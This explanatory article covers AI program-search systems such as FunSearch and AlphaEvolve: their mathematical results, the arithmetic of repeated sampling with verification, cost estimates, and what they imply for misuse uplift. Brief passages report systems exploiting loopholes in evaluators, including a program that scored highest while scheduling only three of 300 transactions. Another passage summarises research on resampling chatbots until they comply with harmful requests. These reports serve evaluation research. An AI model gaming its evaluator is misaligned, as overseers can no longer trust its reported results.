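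Theorists are more interested in the *exponent* of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows as matrices get larger. With exponent ω, multiplying two n×n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations. The usual method has an exponent of 3, Strassen's about 2.807 and the 48-multiplication method about 2.792. Less direct techniques had already lowered the best bound to 2.371339. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.371177.

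The researchers made more than half of that improvement themselves by reformulating the problem and designing a new program to solve it, which lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve's changes to the program brought the total reduction to 0.000162. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on a graphics processor, far longer than FunSearch could have allowed. The researchers then rounded the final solution to exact fractions and recomputed the bound in exact arithmetic, so the proof doesn't rely on approximate decimals.

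### Dozens of problems at once

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from several branches of mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of them and improved it on about 20 percent. Most of the improvements were small. One concerned the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping, which is 12 in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 balls, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

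On many of these problems, as with the matrices, the evolved programs were search methods. Each program received the best construction so far and a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Programs that made large gains from a poor start tended to score best early on, and programs that made fine adjustments did so later. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a single call to the language model can start a search through millions of constructions. Counting only the model's samples therefore understates the amount of trial and error.

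Georgiev and Gómez-Serrano worked with Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner to extend the test to 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Some of the 67 were already solved, so AlphaEvolve could at best match the known result on those. The team reported every problem it tried, which makes these figures more useful than most accounts of AI in mathematics. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

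Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have obtained any one of the results after a few months of work. He and his colleagues, who were not experts in many of the fields, got comparable results in a day or two.

The non-experts in this case were professional mathematicians, one of whom had won the Fields Medal, so the remark is weaker evidence than it sounds that such a system can stand in for expertise. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when a specialist in the problem was using it, because the advice in the prompt had so much influence on the result. The remark does show that skilled people can save a lot of time in a neighbouring field, but it provides little evidence about beginners.

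Sometimes a very small hint was enough to improve AlphaEvolve's results. In one problem, the goal was to find the smallest set of points with a certain property on a q-by-q grid. Mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) of the q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, which is much less for large q. The researchers ran it again and told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, but not how to do it. AlphaEvolve quickly found sets that left out some fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known result.

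The choice of score also affected the results. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, the search was faster and did better with a score based on the distances between the cylinders. The obvious score, the number of touching cylinders, gives no credit for a near miss. Georgiev and colleagues also saw the system exploit loopholes in some of their evaluators.

An evaluator can test only finitely many cases, but mathematicians usually want a rule that holds for every case. For one family of problems, the team scored each program on many prime numbers to encourage general constructions. A second AI system, Deep Think, then wrote a proof that one of these constructions always works, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check line by line. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked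 it by hand.

### Savings in data centres and elsewhere

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. One task was assigning computing jobs to machines in its data centres, an online packing problem like FunSearch's. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are idle, which wastes the spare capacity. As in FunSearch, the evolved function only scored the options. The scheduling software had already ruled out unsuitable machines, so a bad function could waste capacity but couldn't make an impossible assignment.

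The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. The engineers then tested the winning function on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and finally measured its effect in the data centres. The function recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. FunSearch's packing rules suited only one kind of batch, but that weakness matters less here because Google just needs a rule that suits its own workloads.

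AlphaEvolve also worked on the software and chips that run AI models. It sped up an important piece of code for training Gemini by 23 percent on average, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. It also sped up part of a widely used model component by 32 percent. The evaluator tested each edited version of that part against the original on random inputs. Because such tests can miss rare errors, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. AlphaEvolve also found some unnecessary bits to remove from a chip circuit, although other design tools independently found the same bits.

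By 2026 Google was offering the system to other companies, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a wide range of uses:

- Improvements to a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent.
- A model for planning the flow of power through an electricity grid found workable solutions more than 88 percent of the time, up from 14 percent.
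- New quantum circuits for simulating molecules had a tenth of the error of earlier designs.
- The delivery company FM Logistic found routes that were 10.4 percent more efficient, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year.

Some of these come from biology, chemistry and physics, but AlphaEvolve was improving software and circuit designs. It wasn't running laboratory experiments.

### Where the method stops

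Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve needs an automatic evaluator, which puts tasks that require manual experimentation out of its scope. They concentrated on mathematics, computer science and system optimisation because an automatic evaluator is usually available in those fields. AlphaEvolve's evaluator can be far slower and use far more computing power than FunSearch's, but it still has to work without a person carrying out each test.

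Georgiev and colleagues found that even with an evaluator, AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when the score didn't improve smoothly as candidates got better. It did best when standard ideas were enough to reach a result but nobody had spent the time to find the right combination. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

Newer models have since gone well beyond this. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model produced ten results on longstanding problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, presents an OpenAI method that lowers the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4, an improvement about 750 times as large as the one AlphaEvolve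 had contributed to in August. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that in November OpenAI released a 111-page preprint arguing that 9/4 is the exact value, along with a partial machine-checked proof.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve therefore no longer represent the best AI can do in mathematics. They are still useful evidence about misuse, because they show how much people achieved with weaker models once they could reliably check the output.

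## How does checking turn a low success rate into a dependable result?

Someone with a reliable check can estimate in advance how many attempts a task will take and what it will cost, based on the generator's success rate at that task and the price of producing and checking one candidate.

### How many attempts it takes

If a candidate is right with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. Two independent candidates are both wrong with probability (1 − p)², and k of them are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

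1 − (1 − p)^k

If one candidate in 1,000 is right, 1,000 attempts give about a 63 percent chance of at least one right answer. The chance reaches 95 percent after about 3,000 attempts and 99 percent after about 4,600. If only one candidate in 10,000 is right, reaching the same chances takes about ten times as many attempts.

A success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 1,000 in this example. The same arithmetic applies to whole searches. Four of FunSearch's 140 runs reached its cap set record, or about one in 35.

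### What a success costs

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of a correct answer. They count the cost of running the model. A person who doesn't know which answer is correct also has to pay for checking each one, so the formula becomes

expected cost per success = (cost to generate + cost to check) / p

Suppose that p is 1/1,000, a candidate costs one cent to generate, and a computer can check it for a tenth of a cent. A success then costs about $11 on average. If checking a candidate instead requires a $500 laboratory test, a success with the same model costs about $500,000. If each test takes a week and the person can run only one at a time, a thousand tests take about 19 years.

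With the $500 test, using a free model would save only $10 per success, while using one that was right one time in ten would save $495,000. Evidence that a model rarely succeeds is therefore more reassuring when testing is expensive than when it is cheap.

Erol and colleagues also compare the model's cost with the price of hiring an expert, which is a useful way to think about uplift. If an expert would do the job for $5,000, the model is worth using at $11 but not at $500,000. But someone planning harm might not find an expert willing to help, and would then pay more for the model's help.

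### When wrong answers pass

So far the check has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that it passes every right candidate but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The check passes all 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9 percent of the candidates that pass are right. If f is the share of wrong candidates that pass, the general formula is

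share of passing candidates that are right = p / (p + f(1 − p))

Even a false-pass rate (f) of 1 percent is ten times the success rate (p) here. f can't be much higher than p if at least half of the passing candidates are to be right. A person with a weaker generator therefore needs a more accurate check as well as more attempts.

More attempts don't solve this problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a right answer when someone makes k attempts and picks one of the passing candidates at random. If the check never rejects a right answer, the chance is

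(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k), where s = p + f(1 − p)

Here s is the probability that a candidate passes, whether or not it is right. In the example, the chance of success is about 6 percent after 100 attempts and 9 percent after 1,000. It is still 9 percent after a million, because the person has far more passing candidates but no better way to choose among them.

A second, stricter check can help. If it passes all 100 right candidates and 1 percent of the 999 wrong ones, about 10 wrong ones remain, and 91 percent of the survivors are right. The stricter check can also be much more expensive per candidate, because it is used on only 1,099 candidates instead of 100,000. Suppose it is the $500 laboratory test. For each success, the person spends $11 generating and quickly checking 1,000 candidates, then $5,500 testing about 11 of them in the laboratory. Testing all 1,000 in the laboratory would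 cost $500,000, so even a fairly inaccurate computer check reduces the cost of a success by a factor of about 90.

This calculation assumes that the strict check catches mistakes that the quick one misses. Iyengar tested language models as checkers, using eight as judges and taking a majority vote of several judgements. On a set of mathematics problems, 51 percent of wrong answers passed with one judgement and 53 percent with nine. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake. On a set of science questions, nine judgements let through a quarter fewer wrong answers than one did. With 64 candidates per question, this raised the final success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

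Code tests can pass incorrect programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a more thorough set to check whether it was correct. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the basic tests and fail the thorough ones. Some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had.

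Stroebl and colleagues also found that if a false pass does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison. This was because the models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and a program that passed on the remaining hard problems was more likely to be wrong.

The false-pass rate depends on the generator as well as the check. Iyengar found that 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31 percent of those from GPT-4o, whose mistakes are presumably subtler. GPT-4o is still the better choice because it writes many more correct programs. But a check's accuracy measured with one model may not hold for another.

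A check that wrongly rejects right answers does less harm than one that accepts wrong answers. If it rejects half of the right answers, a success takes twice as many attempts. For formal proofs, Stroebl and colleagues assume the checker never accepts a wrong proof, so a person can keep trying until a proof passes and then rely on it.

### Measuring success against the number of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts help. They gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and recorded *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. The problems included competition programming (CodeContests), school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), and faults in real software projects (SWE-bench Lite).

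| Model | Problems | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

On the software problems, a weaker model with 250 attempts per problem and an automatic check did better than the best system then available, which solved 43 percent with one attempt each. Repeated attempts could also cost less. Five attempts per problem by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6 percent for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem by GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39.

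The software tests were unreliable for 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems. The same program could pass on one run and fail on the next, so with 250 attempts, a wrong program had many chances to pass by luck. Brown and colleagues got similar results when they left these problems out.

The mathematics figures may include lucky guesses, because Brown and colleagues compared only the final answer with the known one. They read 105 solutions to the school problems that had correct final answers, and over 90 percent followed valid steps. But those solutions came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much better model than Pythia-160M, so some of Pythia's 57 percent could still be luck.

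The mathematics problems also show that extra attempts help little without a way to check them. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 attempts per problem to 10,000, its coverage on MATH, the share of problems with at least one right answer, rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But a user who didn't already know the answers would have had to pick one of the 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the one that a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two methods. The largest improvement from the extra attempts was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent of problems answered correctly.

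Voting fails here because a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts will never be the most common one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that extra attempts can even make voting less accurate. If a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, the right answer might win the vote by luck in a small sample, but it almost certainly won't in a large one.

More recently, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same gap. Doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage on a set of hard problems from 60.3 to 68.9 percent, but a model trained to pick the right answer stayed at about 38 percent. All these experiments used models much weaker than today's best, so the percentages are out of date. The reason for the gap applies to models of any strength, because people can't use a rare right answer if they can't recognise it.

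### Why the average is a poor guide

The formula for repeated attempts applies to one problem at a time. Applying it to a model's average score on a test gives results that are far too optimistic. Gemma-2B averaged about two correct attempts in 10,000 on a set of programming problems. If every problem had been equally hard for it, 10,000 attempts at each would have solved about 86 percent of them, but they solved 7.1 percent.

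In Iyengar's analysis of Brown and colleagues' data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 27 percent of its attempts at 128 MATH problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96 percent of them. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding a second model helped little because it mostly failed on the same ones.

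The formula works well for any single problem. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tested repeated attempts to solve individual mathematics problems and to get chatbots to comply with individual harmful requests. In both settings, each extra attempt reduced the chance of having failed every time by a roughly constant factor, as the formula predicts. The average across cases improved more slowly because a few were very hard. Bay and Yearick found that a small model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed from one batch of 256 attempts to the next.

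A person planning harm needs to know p, the model's success rate, for the particular problem they want to solve. An average score across many problems doesn't give them that, because a model with a low average might still solve their problem one time in twenty, and a model with a high average might never solve it. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that giving every problem the same small number of attempts doesn't settle how the model would do with many more.

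Repetition also works only if p is above zero. Almost any model could in principle produce any text by chance, so p is rarely exactly zero, but it can be so small that no feasible number of attempts is enough. The Pythia models didn't solve any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each, and Brown and colleagues suspect the models had seen too little code in training.

The attempts must also differ from one another. A model that always gives the same answer is no more likely to succeed in a thousand attempts than in one, so Brown and colleagues used a setting that adds randomness to the model's choice of words. Training can also affect how much the attempts vary. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), it can make a model more likely to be right on its first attempt but less likely to be right at least once in 256. A developer who looked only at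 the first attempt could therefore misjudge which of two models would be more useful to someone who can check the answers.

### Keeping the steps that work

In Brown and colleagues' experiments, models started every attempt from scratch. The researchers suggested that models might do better if they could learn from earlier attempts, especially with feedback from a checker. The gain can be very large when a task has several steps.

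Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model gets each step right one time in ten. If the person can test only the finished product, all ten steps have to be right in the same attempt, which happens once in 10 billion attempts. If the person can test each step and keep it once it is right, each step takes ten attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 100.

Even occasional checks make a large difference:

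| When the person can check | Average number of attempts | Steps in each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 10 billion | 10 |
| Halfway and at the end | 200,000 | 5 |
| After every two steps | 500 | 2 |
| After every step | 100 | 1 |

The model is equally bad in every row, but a single check at the halfway point turns an impractically long search into one that a computer could finish quickly, provided that each check takes little computation.

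Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove a similar result for a model that writes a string of D zeros and ones at random, when only one string is right. Each call to the model produces one digit. If the model has to finish each string before anyone checks it, finding the right one takes D × 2^D calls on average. With a perfect check after every digit, it takes an average of 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

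The idea predates language models. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the average falls to 500.

The safe is an unusually easy case because a dial that has clicked never has to move again. In other tasks, a step can look right and still lead to a dead end. The checker in Botta and colleagues' proof can always tell whether an unfinished answer could still become correct, but they acknowledge that real checkers are less accurate.

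Mistakes in the step checks also add up. If each check in the ten-step example passes 1 percent of wrong steps, about 8 percent of the steps that pass are wrong, and only 42 percent of finished products have all ten steps right. With an accurate test of the finished product, the person could throw away the bad ones and start again. Getting a correct product this way would take about 220 attempts in total, still far fewer than 10 billion.

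### Graded scores and evolutionary search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve used a graded score to make progress on problems they couldn't divide into ten neat steps. A program that scored a little better than the others was a partial success, which the system could keep and build on. Simon argued that signs of progress play the same role in problem solving as stable intermediate forms do in biological evolution, because both let a search keep what it has gained.

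*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules for choosing which earlier program the model should modify next. One simple rule picks the highest-scoring program 85 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. The random choices give weaker programs a chance to lead to better ones.

With a pass/fail check, every program has the same score until one succeeds, so choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. The search can't build on partial progress, and the person again needs about 1/p attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

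A graded score helps only if better scores tend to lead towards a solution. Leleu and colleagues point out that programs don't vary smoothly, so a small edit can ruin a good program, and two programs with similar scores may have nothing in common. A search can also get stuck on a fairly good design, a problem FunSearch's islands were meant to reduce.

People can sometimes design a more informative score, as researchers did for AlphaEvolve's problem about touching cylinders. The researchers had to understand the problem well enough to recognize partial progress.

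## How much of the result comes from the model, and what does such a system cost?

Suppose the bookkeeper's spreadsheet software has a tool that tries every common date format and keeps whichever combination best matches her colleague's work. If the tool gets all 500 dates right, the language model has given her no uplift, even if it also wrote a working program. Anyone with an evaluator can also use it with ordinary search, so FunSearch and AlphaEvolve should be compared with the same evaluator paired with a conventional way of proposing candidates, such as random changes to a program or a general-purpose solver.

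A discovery is no evidence that the model is dangerous if ordinary search would have done just as well. If the model improved on ordinary search, it matters how good the model had to be and how much the search cost.

### FunSearch with parts removed

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their ablations on one problem, the search for the full symmetric admissible set of 3,003 strings of length 15. They ran each version of the system five times.

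| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (every prompt shows only the starting program) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton (the model's code must list all the strings in order) | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

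Five runs of each version are too few to compare the versions by counting successes. If removing a component made no difference and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would come from the full system 22 percent of the time by chance. The average size of the sets is better evidence, and it fell most when the team removed the skeleton or the evolution. With a single island, the search still found large sets, but never a full-size one.

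The random version replaced the model with a hand-written procedure that inserts a new calculation into a program, deletes one, or swaps one operation for another. The researchers tried to make sure it could in principle produce FunSearch's best programs, and they kept finding operations they had to add by hand. Even after more than 50 million programs, its best set had no more than 2,763 strings. This was still better than they had expected, and they took it as a sign that the skeleton and the evolutionary search contribute a lot.

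On this problem, the model needed far fewer attempts than random changes did. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a critical review of FunSearch, reports the team's figures for its best run. The run started from a set of 1,842 strings and reached 2,535 after 840 calls to the model, 2,928 after about 88,500, and all 3,003 after about 1.7 million. Random changes took over a million attempts to reach about 2,200.

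But every version in the table used a symmetry that the researchers had noticed in earlier results, which made the problem easier. Without it, even the full system failed on strings of this length. The model also made no difference on the smallest problems. A standard solver found the full set for strings of length 9 without help, and for lengths 10 and 11 with extra constraints from a mathematician. FunSearch's clear advantage over the solver began at length 12.

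StarCoder is a weaker model with 15 billion parameters that anyone can download. It never found the full set, but its largest sets were still big enough to beat the previous record for the lower bound on the cap set capacity.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating one of these searches with StarCoder would cost $800 to $1,400. That pays for 15 graphics processors and five servers for two days, enough to write and test about two million programs. In the best run, most of the improvement came from the first 840 programs, which would cost less than a dollar at that price.

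The estimate covers one search, whether or not it succeeds. If two in five searches succeed, as they did with Codey, each success costs $2,000 to $3,500 on average. Only 4 of 140 runs produced the cap set record. If each of those runs cost about as much as the search in the estimate, one success would cost roughly $28,000 to $49,000 on average.

### A model that doesn't know the problem

Davis thinks people gave FunSearch's language model too much credit. Nobody tells the model that it is working on cap sets or how the skeleton will use its function. Davis points out that without this information, even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability could not use that ability. The results are therefore no evidence that the model knows mathematics or can reason about it. Davis gives "99.99% of the credit" for exploiting the symmetry to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, a member of the team.

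Davis also asks which other problems the team tried. The paper describes four and doesn't mention any failures, so a reader can't tell how often the method works on a new problem.

AlphaEvolve has reduced errors in DNA sequencing and made Google's data centres more efficient. These results count against Davis's earlier view that there was essentially no reason to think FunSearch or related methods would help with pressing problems in science and engineering.

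Davis's main criticism is fair, but it isn't reassuring about misuse. The model helped to break a record without understanding the problem. A test of a model's understanding of a dangerous subject could therefore underestimate how useful the model would be to someone who already has a skeleton and an evaluator. That person would have to supply the missing understanding, as the FunSearch team did.

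### The same problems without a language model

AlphaEvolve's developers ran their own ablations on two tasks: multiplying matrices and arranging balls around a central ball. For the matrices, they tried five reduced versions:

- one with no evolution
- one with no background information in the prompt
- one that could not revise its own instructions
- one that could change only the way the program measured error, instead of the whole file
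- one that used only a small model

Every ablated version did worse than the full system on average over three runs. But the developers didn't replace the model with ordinary search, so these ablations don't measure uplift.

Berthold, Kamp and colleagues made that comparison for three of AlphaEvolve's geometry problems in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (2026). They used two general-purpose solvers, the commercial FICO Xpress and the open-source SCIP, neither of which uses a language model. The user writes the problem as a set of formulas, and the solver searches for the numbers that satisfy them best.

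| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread 16 points evenly in a plane (lower is better) | 12.88927 | 12.88924 |
| Spread 14 points evenly in three dimensions (lower is better) | 4.16585 | 4.16578 |
| Fit 32 circles into a square with the largest total radius (higher is better) | 2.93794 | 2.93957 |

For the points, the score is the squared ratio of the longest to the shortest distance between any two of them. The solvers did better each time, though by tiny margins. Berthold and colleagues checked their solutions with AlphaEvolve's own validation code, so only the source of the candidates differed. On these problems, the language model gave no uplift to someone who knew how to use a solver.

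Three problems are a small sample, and some of the researchers work for FICO, which sells one of the solvers. The researchers also chose problems that they could write as short formulas. A data-centre simulator would be much harder to write that way, but AlphaEvolve can work with one directly.

A beginner might also not know how to write the formulas. For example, the researchers made the problem about points easier by working with squared distances and fixing the shortest one at 1. They suggest that AI discovery systems could use solvers as tools. A language model that helped a beginner set up a solver would give that person real uplift, even if an expert gained nothing.

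### Whether evolution is necessary

Anyone who wants to copy these systems would also want to know how complicated the software has to be. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. In the first, the model writes many programs independently and the researchers keep the best. In the second, the model writes a batch of programs, sees a random selection of those that ran without crashing, and writes another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs when it builds a prompt.

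Each method had $20 to spend on models for each of nine AlphaEvolve problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and sampling in batches did so on six. The table gives four examples, with AlphaEvolve's results for reference.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
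| Balls touching a central ball in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

AlphaEvolve did far better than the others on the problem about touching balls. It probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the table doesn't show that its evolutionary search made the difference. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is fairer, but it uses only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem because the experiments were expensive.

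In its ablations, FunSearch never found the full set without evolution, which seems to contradict this result. The choice of model may explain the difference. In FunSearch, Codey wrote a short function that ranked strings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both simple methods used, can write a complete optimisation program in one attempt. Much of the search may therefore have moved from the system around the model into the programs the model writes.

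Gideoni and colleagues found that how people set up a problem mattered more than which method they chose. The last row of the table concerns an inequality from Fourier analysis, for which AlphaEvolve had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions. Every method then reached 0.3482 for the same $20, a further gain about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

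Hints in the prompt helped too. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in three out of three runs when the prompt included expert advice on how to pack circles, and in one out of three when it included only a minimal description. A comparison between two systems can therefore be misleading if one gets better hints.

Smith (2026), an independent researcher, found something similar in biology software. The system in *The Little Scientist* made a model work through a hypothesis, a prediction, a test and a review of the result in every round. It wrote a program for finding short patterns in DNA that outperformed a standard tool. Smith then tested which parts had helped, following a plan registered in advance. Seven of the ten versions that worked in rounds failed to beat independent samples from the same model. The full system did worse than independent sampling and used seven to eight times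 as much text. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required input and output, and its last attempt.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary systems on five tasks, running each system 40 times per task, with 200 steps in each run. On a task about sending data cheaply between data centres, EvoX ranked last when each system had one run, but first when each could keep the best of 40. Most papers report only one to three runs, so their rankings may be wrong.

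Oved and colleagues draw their conclusions about the three evolutionary systems and include sampling without evolution only as a reference line in their graphs. Despite its title, the paper therefore doesn't settle whether evolution beats simple sampling. They also found that a high score may not reflect a better solution. In a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, one program scheduled only three but scored more than four times as high as any legitimate one, because the evaluator never checked that all the transactions had been scheduled.

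These studies suggest that someone misusing a model wouldn't need anything as elaborate as AlphaEvolve. A short script that samples many programs from a strong model and keeps the best one may do nearly as well. Safety testers could run the same script, so they have little reason to test a model only one attempt at a time.

### Ten records for $28

In September 2026, *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reported ten new circle-packing records that cost $27.72 to find. The aim was again to fit a given number of circles into a square so that their radii add up to the largest total. The system was about 400 lines of Python, ran overnight on a home computer, and used the model Claude Fable 5.1 to rewrite a solver. Packomania, a website that has collected such records since 1998, accepted all ten. The new records are for packings of between 101 and 114 circles and beat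 the old ones by 2.4 to 5.4 percent.

The model contributed only a small part of this result. Sander's table of results shows that the starting solver had beaten all ten records before the model made its first proposal. Over the next 14 rounds, the model raised the total score across 12 packing problems from 59.39 to 59.98, or about 1 percent. Nearly all of that gain came in the first five rounds, which cost $4.96. The remaining nine rounds cost $22.76 and raised the score by 0.02.

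It therefore matters who wrote the starting solver, and Sander doesn't say. The paper calls it a simple solver and lists the standard optimisation methods it combines. If a person wrote it, ordinary search broke the records and the model only refined the results. But an AI assistant helped with the project's infrastructure, so a language model may have written the solver before Sander began counting the cost. In that case the model deserves more of the credit, and the $27.72 excludes the cost of the most valuable part of its work.

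The old records were also easy to beat. The record for 101 circles was a total radius of 5.164, while the records for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles were all lower. Anyone could have beaten those four by adding tiny circles in the gaps of the 101-circle packing. Sander's system also tried 26 and 32 circles, which AlphaEvolve and others had already worked on, but set no new record for either.

This run shows that one person can operate such a system cheaply. It is weak evidence of uplift, because the model's measured contribution was about 1 percent and nobody outside the project can tell who wrote the rest.

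### Proofs for a few hundred dollars

AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind described in May 2026, applies the method to mathematical proofs. The evaluator is Lean, a programming language for proofs whose checker verifies every logical step. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 353 open questions from a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The system solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences, not counting any that a manual review found to be wrongly translated into Lean.

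The system starts with a formal statement of the problem and a gap where the proof should be. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fills in part of the proof, and Lean reports any errors. The model revises its work and tries again. It can leave smaller gaps to fill later, but the proof counts only when none remain.

The FunSearch team hadn't seen how to score half-finished proofs. AlphaProof Nexus does this by having a cheaper model compare and rank them, much as a rating system ranks chess players. An evolutionary search then builds on the proofs with the highest ratings. These ratings can be wrong, but they only guide the search, and the finished proof still has to pass Lean's check. The system can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind program trained to write proofs in Lean.

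Tsoukalas and colleagues later tested a much simpler agent on the nine problems. It was just a model that wrote, checked and revised its answers, without evolutionary search or access to AlphaProof. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems and about twice as expensive on most of the others. The researchers credit the simple agent's success to better language models and to Lean's error messages.

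The comparison used these nine problems because they were the ones the full system had already solved. It shows that the simple agent could solve all nine too, but not how many of the 353 it would have solved by itself, or whether it would have solved any that the full system missed.

The reported cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem also leaves out the failed searches on the other 344 Erdős problems. If every search had cost $300, the whole project would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem. The real figure could be higher, because failed searches ran to the limit of 3,000 rounds.

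How much this matters depends on what the person wants. A mathematician who is happy to solve any Erdős problem can spread the cost over all 353 and get nine results, but someone who needs one particular problem solved may pay for a long search and get nothing.

In a sample of the failures, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem. In other cases it relied on "established" theorems that don't exist. A human reader might have missed some of these mistakes, but Lean doesn't accept a proof with a gap, so the mistakes wasted money without producing a false result.

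### What an individual can use

In December 2025, Google announced that it was offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025). It opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Customers need to supply only a starting program and an evaluator, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). The payments company Klarna used it to test nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest systems for training AI models.

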